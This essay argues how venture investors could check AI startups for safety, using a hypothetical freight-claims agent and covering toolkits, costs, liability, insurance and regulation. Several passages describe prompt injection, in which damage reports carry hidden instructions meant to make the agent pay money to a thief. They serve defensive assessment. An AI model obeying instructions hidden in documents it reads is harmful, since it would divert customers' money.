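| Subject | What to ask Cormorant | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and misuse | Who would want to abuse the agent, and how? | The founders haven't thought about fraudulent claims. |
| Permissions | What can the agent do without a person's approval? | It can pay money into a new account. |
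| Security | Where do you keep customers' passwords? | In a file that the agent can open. |
| Data | Whose documents do you train on, and did they agree? | Customers' claims, and the customers don't know. |
| Dependence on another firm's model | What happens if that firm changes or withdraws it? | Customers would notice before the founders did. |
| Founders' plans | What will the agent do in a year, and what would make you delay that? | Everything, by spring, whatever the tests show. |

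The question about permissions is probably the most useful, because an investor can check the settings instead of trusting the founders. The investor can also give the agent ten damage reports that contain hidden instructions. If the agent obeys such instructions one time in five, there is an 89% chance that it will obey at least one of the ten. The repair may only require having a person approve every new account.

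Answers about the founders' plans are the weakest evidence, since promises are easy to make. But they are the only evidence about next year's product, and the investor can compare a written answer with what the founders later do.

Cormorant needs little checking for dangerous capabilities because it rents its model and adds no knowledge of weapons or hacking to it. A startup that trains its own model on data about viruses needs closer checking. An investor should ask early whether a company trains or substantially alters models and, if it does, pay a specialist to check them.

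Some of these answers also affect the investor's own returns. Fehlinger, writing in ImpactAlpha, doubted that an investor could back a digital health company at Series A if nobody could say where its training data came from.

### Toolkits, and what came of using them

Project Liberty Institute, Reframe Venture and ImpactVC, which ran the survey of 56 venture investors, released a Responsible AI Due Diligence Toolkit in December 2025. Investors who don't know what to ask can use its questions. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), the questions vary with a startup's sector and stage, and investors can add them to their existing checks. They cover blind spots and hidden "debt", meaning problems that a company postpones and has to deal with later, such as heavy dependence on one supplier's model. Reframe Venture's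 *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) calls the toolkit a first version and tells investors to use it to work out which few questions matter for a particular company, not to send it to founders as a form.

That advice suits a seed round, where an investor may have only one call in which to ask questions. But many of the subjects concern the company's own prospects. For example, a startup that can't switch models may be a poor investment without endangering anyone.

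Venture investors had at least one earlier toolkit. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, describes a risk register that Radical Ventures, a fund specializing in AI, has published and uses in its own decisions. The register lists things that could go wrong, and the investor scores each by likelihood and severity. It also suggests remedies, so the investor can put enough money in the round to pay for them. Radical intends the scores to guide a discussion, not to decide it.

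Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) built the much longer *Responsible AI Question Bank* from 382 questions in five existing frameworks, including those of the US standards agency, the European Union and Microsoft. They merged overlapping questions and added others from the EU's AI Act and an international management standard, ending with 245. The questions come in three levels, for executives, managers and engineers. An executive might be asked whether users can understand the system's results, and an engineer whether the team tried the simplest model that would do the job.

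Lee and colleagues tried an early version of their question bank on eight early-stage research projects at an Australian national research organization in 2023. Each interview lasted an hour and a half and covered three to five questions on each of eight principles, such as fairness and privacy, or about three minutes a question. At that pace, the full bank would take 12 hours, and a 42-question version for investors, which the team developed in a project involving 28 companies, would take about two.

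The questions brought up things that people had missed. For example, the leader of a drug discovery project hadn't considered who owned the chemical formulas that the team shared through university databases, though this is a legal risk to the project rather than a danger to the public. Teams that had barely started couldn't say much about how accurate their systems would be, and some people thought there were too many questions. Lee and colleagues responded by marking the stage of development at which each question makes sense.

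Some of the investor version would still be a poor fit for Cormorant. One of its measures is the percentage of AI roles and responsibilities a company has defined, which two founders can bring to 100% in about an hour.

None of this shows that a toolkit changed an investment. The trial on research projects involved no investors. The investors who helped develop the shorter version mostly commented on whether the questions were clear and usable. Reframe reports that interest in its toolkit is growing fast, but UK Private Capital (2026), a trade body, says that fewer than half of the investors Reframe surveyed include responsible AI in their due diligence.

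There is better evidence from larger companies. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes a coalition of investors that has approached 44 of the 150 companies in a benchmark of digital firms since 2022, concentrating on those with no published AI principles. Fourteen more companies then announced AI principles, bringing the total to 47. Investors' questions may therefore get a response, though publishing principles is easy, and companies had many other reasons to do it in those years.

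A fund could produce stronger evidence with little effort by writing down its decision and proposed terms for every deal before using a toolkit, then recording what changed afterwards. Finding no change across fifty deals would also be informative.

### The case for leaving safety out of a first investment

Many of the companies that Y Combinator (YC) funds are still just ideas, with no product to test for security flaws. Products also change, so no single check is fully sufficient, whenever it happens. If Cormorant gives its agent control of the payouts four months after Demo Day, a check at Demo Day would miss the resulting risk.

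An investor who runs safety checks also risks losing the deal to a faster fund. If a week of checks adds 4 percentage points to that risk, and Cormorant's lead investor expects to make $500,000 on the deal, the delay costs the investor $20,000 on average. That could easily be as much as the checks themselves cost.

A check may also achieve nothing if the investor only declines to invest. With forty interested funds, Cormorant can replace that fund, and its founders have no reason to tell the others why it declined. A check protects shippers from theft only if the founders fix the problem, so it does more good when it comes from an investor the founders badly want than from the twelfth angel in the round.

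Fund managers may also think they have no right to consider harms that don't affect returns, because they owe a duty to their limited partners. Dotan and Pandian, in a blog post for the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, give the example of a social media company whose algorithms could addict its users without hurting its profits. They suggest that managers tell limited partners, when raising a fund, how far they will take such harms into account. That seems sufficient for new funds, because managers and investors write the partnership agreement together and can include this in it. It helps less with a fund that has already raised its money on the promise of returns alone.

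The large laboratories already test the models that most startups rent, and for some dangers that is enough. A fund that specializes in freight can add nothing to a laboratory's tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. But the laboratory doesn't decide what Cormorant connects the model to. If the model resists 99 out of 100 hidden instructions, a thief who sends 100 damage reports, each containing one, has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Whether that costs anybody money depends on the agent's permissions, which Cormorant sets.

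Aran and Packin set out a broader objection, that innovation requires accepting occasional failures. On this view, venture capital works because it is fast and informal, and compulsory checks would make it bureaucratic and discourage investors from backing unproven science or unusual founders. Germany's Neuer Markt, a stock exchange for young companies, had strict rules and still suffered widespread fraud before it collapsed. This is a reasonable argument against a legal requirement, but a much weaker one against a fund choosing to spend an afternoon reviewing an agent's permissions.

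### Checking a few companies, and checking again later

The objection about cost is weaker if investors screen companies first. The OECD suggests that firms with too many AI systems to assess in depth use a short questionnaire for all of them and examine only those that look risky. At $20,000 a company, full checks on the 631 companies in YC's three 2026 batches would cost $12.6 million, or 4% of the $315.5 million YC invested in them. If YC instead spent two hours screening each company, at $250 an hour, and then fully checked a tenth of them, the cost would be about $1.6 million, or 0.5% of the investment.

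The OECD prioritizes risks by how severe the harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is. It also lists uses that existing frameworks treat as high-risk, such as hiring, credit, schooling, policing and mental health advice. Dotan and Pandian likewise suggest sorting by type of application. This works for many startups. For example, a radiology practice built around AI needs a close look, while a company that plans corporate events probably doesn't.

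A questionnaire based only on a list of sectors would clear Cormorant, because freight claims aren't on the list. It could also miss a startup that gives AI agents their own debit cards. A better questionnaire would ask about both the sector and what the system can do without a person's approval.

Investors can deal with changing products by attaching conditions to money they haven't yet paid. Dotan and Pandian mention putting expectations into the term sheet, the document that sets out a deal, or into a side agreement. Cormorant's lead investor could hold back $500,000 of its $2.5 million until an outside tester has tried to trick the agent. It would be better still to require Cormorant to pass the test before the agent pays anyone by itself, so that the check happens when there is something to examine, however much the product has changed since Demo Day.

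Safety conditions can be hard to impose and to enforce. The standard safe has no clause of this kind, and a founder with several offers can take one without it. If Cormorant fails the test and is about to run out of cash, withholding the $500,000 could destroy the lead's own investment, so the lead will be tempted to waive the condition. A condition that sets the founders back a week is more credible than one that could close the company.

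### One check for everyone

An accelerator or lead investor could check each company once and share the result with everyone. This would save money and largely solve the problem of speed, because every investor at Demo Day would start with the same findings. The OECD recommends something similar at "control points", the few companies in a supply chain that deal with many others. Its examples include chipmakers and the makers of large general-purpose models.

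YC resembles a control point in that it deals with hundreds of startups and investors a year. However, the OECD expects control points to face audits or regulation, so that others can see how carefully they work, and an accelerator's admissions face nothing comparable. The OECD also tells companies to find out whether the control point does its own due diligence. Investors who practice proxy due diligence assume that it does without checking.

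A single careful check by an accelerator compares well with the current practice of leaving checks to individual investors. Suppose a check finds a flaw 80% of the time. If each of Cormorant's thirteen investors has only a 10% chance of checking, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. If an accelerator always checks, the chance is 80%.

The danger of using one safety check for a whole batch of startups is that its mistakes happen together. Suppose 20 startups in a batch of 200 have agents that obey hidden instructions. If a different person checks each company, and each misses the flaw one time in five, about four of the 20 get through. If the accelerator uses one method for the whole batch, and there is a one in five chance that the method overlooks this kind of flaw, usually none get through but sometimes all 20 do. The average is still four, but in the bad case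 a thief can use one trick to rob the customers of 20 companies. As in a cascade that starts with an accelerator's verdict, the other investors have stopped looking because they believe somebody has already checked.

The best protection is a second check by someone who uses a different method. If all 20 companies in a batch shared a flaw, and a second checker examined a random 10% of companies and caught the flaw 80% of the time, the checker would have about an 81% chance of finding it in at least one of them. The accelerator would then know to recheck the others. It could also help later investors by publishing what it had and hadn't tested, so that they could focus on what remained.

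The accelerator also has a reason to be lenient, because YC owns part of every company in the batch and gains when they raise money easily. A lead investor who has already signed has a similar reason, and an outside tester whom the accelerator pays has a weaker version of the same conflict. The shared check is therefore worth having only if someone independent reviews the work of whoever runs it.

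### Who pays for a check and who gains from it

A fund that thinks only of its own money should pay for a check when

cost of the check < fall in the probability of harm × size of the loss × the fund's share of the loss

Suppose there is a 4% chance that a thief diverts $3 million of payouts from Cormorant's customers over the next year. A $20,000 safety check would lead the founders to fix the flaw half the time, which lowers the chance to 2%. On average the check prevents $60,000 of losses (2% of $3 million), three times its cost, so it is worthwhile for society.

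For the lead investor, though, the $20,000 check costs more than it saves. Suppose Cormorant refunds $300,000 to keep its best customers, and the other shippers bear the remaining $2.7 million. The lead owns 6.25% of Cormorant, so its share of the refunds is $18,750. The check saves it 2% of that, or $375. The lead would need to bear a third of the whole $3 million loss for the check to pay for itself.

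| Who bears the $3 million loss | Average saving to Cormorant | Lead's part of that saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cormorant refunds $300,000, shippers bear the rest | $6,000 | $375 |
| The law makes Cormorant repay everyone | $60,000 | $3,750 |

Liability helps indirectly. The lead investor still wouldn't buy the safety check alone, even if Cormorant had to repay everyone. Cormorant would, because spending $20,000 would save it $60,000. The lead should then be happy for Cormorant to pay, since the lead's share of the cost would be $1,250 and its share of the saving $3,750.

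These figures leave out the damage to Cormorant's reputation. If news of the theft would finish the company, the lead stands to lose its whole $2.5 million, and 2% of that is $50,000. The check is then worth its cost to the lead without any change in the law. So whether funds have a selfish reason to want safety checks depends a good deal on whether customers and later investors would punish a startup for harming people. Investors presumably do so least during a boom, when they are keen to overlook problems.

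No such effect applies to rare disasters. Suppose a different startup's system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a check would remove that risk. The check is worth $100,000 to society. An investor with $2.5 million in the company can lose only that amount, so the check is worth at most $250 to that investor. Making the company liable barely changes this, because it doesn't have a billion dollars to pay.

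Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, call the failure to put a price on such harms a market failure. They write the value of an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is how widely the returns vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. If Cormorant's lead expects $500,000, with a spread of $2 million, and λ is 0.1, the investment is worth $300,000. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low when AI is in fashion. At 0.02 the same investment is worth $460,000. The shippers' losses appear in neither figure. They enter E(X) only if somebody charges Cormorant for them.

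An insurer could turn a 4% chance of a future loss into a bill that founders see now. To cover the whole $3 million loss, it would have to charge at least $120,000 a year to a company that hadn't done the safety check and $60,000 to one that had. Tomei and colleagues point to owners of commercial buildings, who installed new roofs and made other improvements to keep their premiums down.

Cormorant will buy this insurance only if the law makes it liable or its customers insist. The insurer must also be able to tell a checked company from an unchecked one. Otherwise it will charge both the same, removing the reward for checking. Tomei and colleagues add that the models' inner workings are hard to assess and that many companies rent the same few models. A fault in one model could bring claims from hundreds of startups in the same week, which insurers especially want to avoid.

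Limited partners could have a larger effect, because managers depend on them to raise the next fund. A $10 million commitment earns the managers about $2 million in fees over ten years. If skipping safety checks raises the chance of losing that commitment by one percentage point, the managers' expected loss is $20,000, the same as the cost of a check. Reframe reports that some large limited partners already require reporting on AI, and it encourages others to start with simple questions.

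Limited partners might not notice a skipped check. Pandian and Dunbar, who helped write a questionnaire for limited partners to use on venture funds, suspected that most such checks on funds were "light touch" where they happened at all. Limited partners also have the least influence over the few famous firms that can raise a new fund very quickly, which are the firms other investors follow.

### What the law requires in 2026

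The EU's AI Act imposes duties mainly on companies that build and use AI systems, and none on a fund merely for investing in such a company. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, the Act bans some uses and requires high-risk systems to meet standards for transparency, quality and security and to pass a formal assessment. Startups now have longer to prepare because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

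A startup that raises a seed round today for software that ranks job applicants could therefore face these duties at about the time of its Series A. The delay makes them less urgent, but a seed investor still has reason to ask about them, because rebuilding a product to meet the rules will cost the investor money too. This part of the Act probably poses little risk to Cormorant. According to ImpactAlpha, investors in Reframe's survey complained more about not knowing what the rules would require, and when, than about the cost of following them.

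In its voluntary guidance, the OECD includes venture capital among the suppliers it expects to do due diligence on AI, though it allows small firms to do less. Most of its examples for investors concern companies they already partly own, where they can raise concerns with managers, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors or sell. An angel with a safe can do little of this, because a safe normally carries no vote until it converts. Such an investor has the most influence in the days before signing.

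In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, criticizes the OECD's final guidance for failing to identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment. The OECD let each company choose its own priorities so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. As a result, a fund with no AI expertise has to find that expertise itself.

In the United States, outsiders can rarely recover money from a venture fund that failed to vet a startup. Aran and Packin explain that courts distinguish poor diligence from misconduct and are reluctant to hold an investor liable for misleading people unless it gave them specific information to rely on in a particular transaction. Even a fund's limited partners have limited rights. Delaware law, which governs many funds, forbids gross negligence and reckless conduct by managers, but partnership agreements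 often narrow those duties further.

Health care is a partial exception. The Justice Department argued that a private equity firm was responsible for a pharmacy's illegal kickbacks because the firm had substantial control over the pharmacy. In 2019, the pharmacy, two executives and the firm agreed to pay $21.36 million. A seed investor with 6% of a company has far less control.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft from members of Congress called the SAFE AI Act (unrelated to SAFE contracts), which would make developers of the most advanced AI models liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it became law, the laboratory whose model Cormorant rents might bear part of a loss like the shippers'. The laboratory would then have more reason to test how its model behaves inside customers' products, and Cormorant might have less.

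Aran and Packin prefer guidance to new obligations. They propose that the US Securities and Exchange Commission describe what reasonable due diligence looks like and protect investors who follow it. The baseline would include verifying accounts, examining the company's governance, and checking its legal compliance and the founders' backgrounds. A crypto exchange that holds customers' money would need far more scrutiny than a small software company. Large deals and deals in sensitive sectors might need an outside audit.

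They also suggest a voluntary code that venture firms could publicly adopt, like the codes many countries have for company boards. Prosecutors and regulators would concentrate on the worst cases. The SEC would in any case find it harder to set standards by bringing cases, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

These proposals are mainly about fraud. An investor could meet every item in the baseline without asking what Cormorant's agent can do, so the code would need a section on safety to help the shippers. A founder who dislikes one fund's checks can go to another, which a single fund can't prevent but a code adopted by all the leading funds could. The code is voluntary, though, and a fund would be most tempted to drop it in a boom, when other funds are winning deals by being quick.

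### Funds and accelerators that select for safety

A few investors include safety in their criteria. According to ImpactAlpha, ex/ante backs tools that increase people's privacy, security and access to reliable information, and Juniper Ventures invests in companies that aim to make AI secure and beneficial. Seldon Lab in San Francisco and Catalyze Impact in London have run programmes for founders working on AI safety.

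These investors choose companies that sell safety products, which is different from checking whether an ordinary product is safe. Ex/ante would probably never consider Cormorant. It might fund a startup that sells Cormorant a filter for hidden instructions, and that could protect the shippers better than any investor's questions. But Cormorant has to want the filter, which again depends on whether it would have to pay for the losses from a theft. Demand for safety products therefore depends on many of the same things as demand for safety checks.

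A well-known safety fund would also become a gatekeeper. If other investors came to treat its backing as a sign that a company's AI was safe, they could rely on it as they now rely on a famous lead investor, even for risks the fund had never examined. For example, a fund that backs a privacy tool because customers need it may not have tested the tool's own security.

Specialist programmes take few companies, so a small change at a large accelerator could reach many more founders. If YC's application form asked what the product could do without a person's approval, and who would be harmed if it went wrong, every applicant would have to think about both questions before they had a deal to lose. Many would write what they thought YC wanted to read, but the partners could ask about the answers in the interview, and investors at Demo Day could compare them with what the product does by then.
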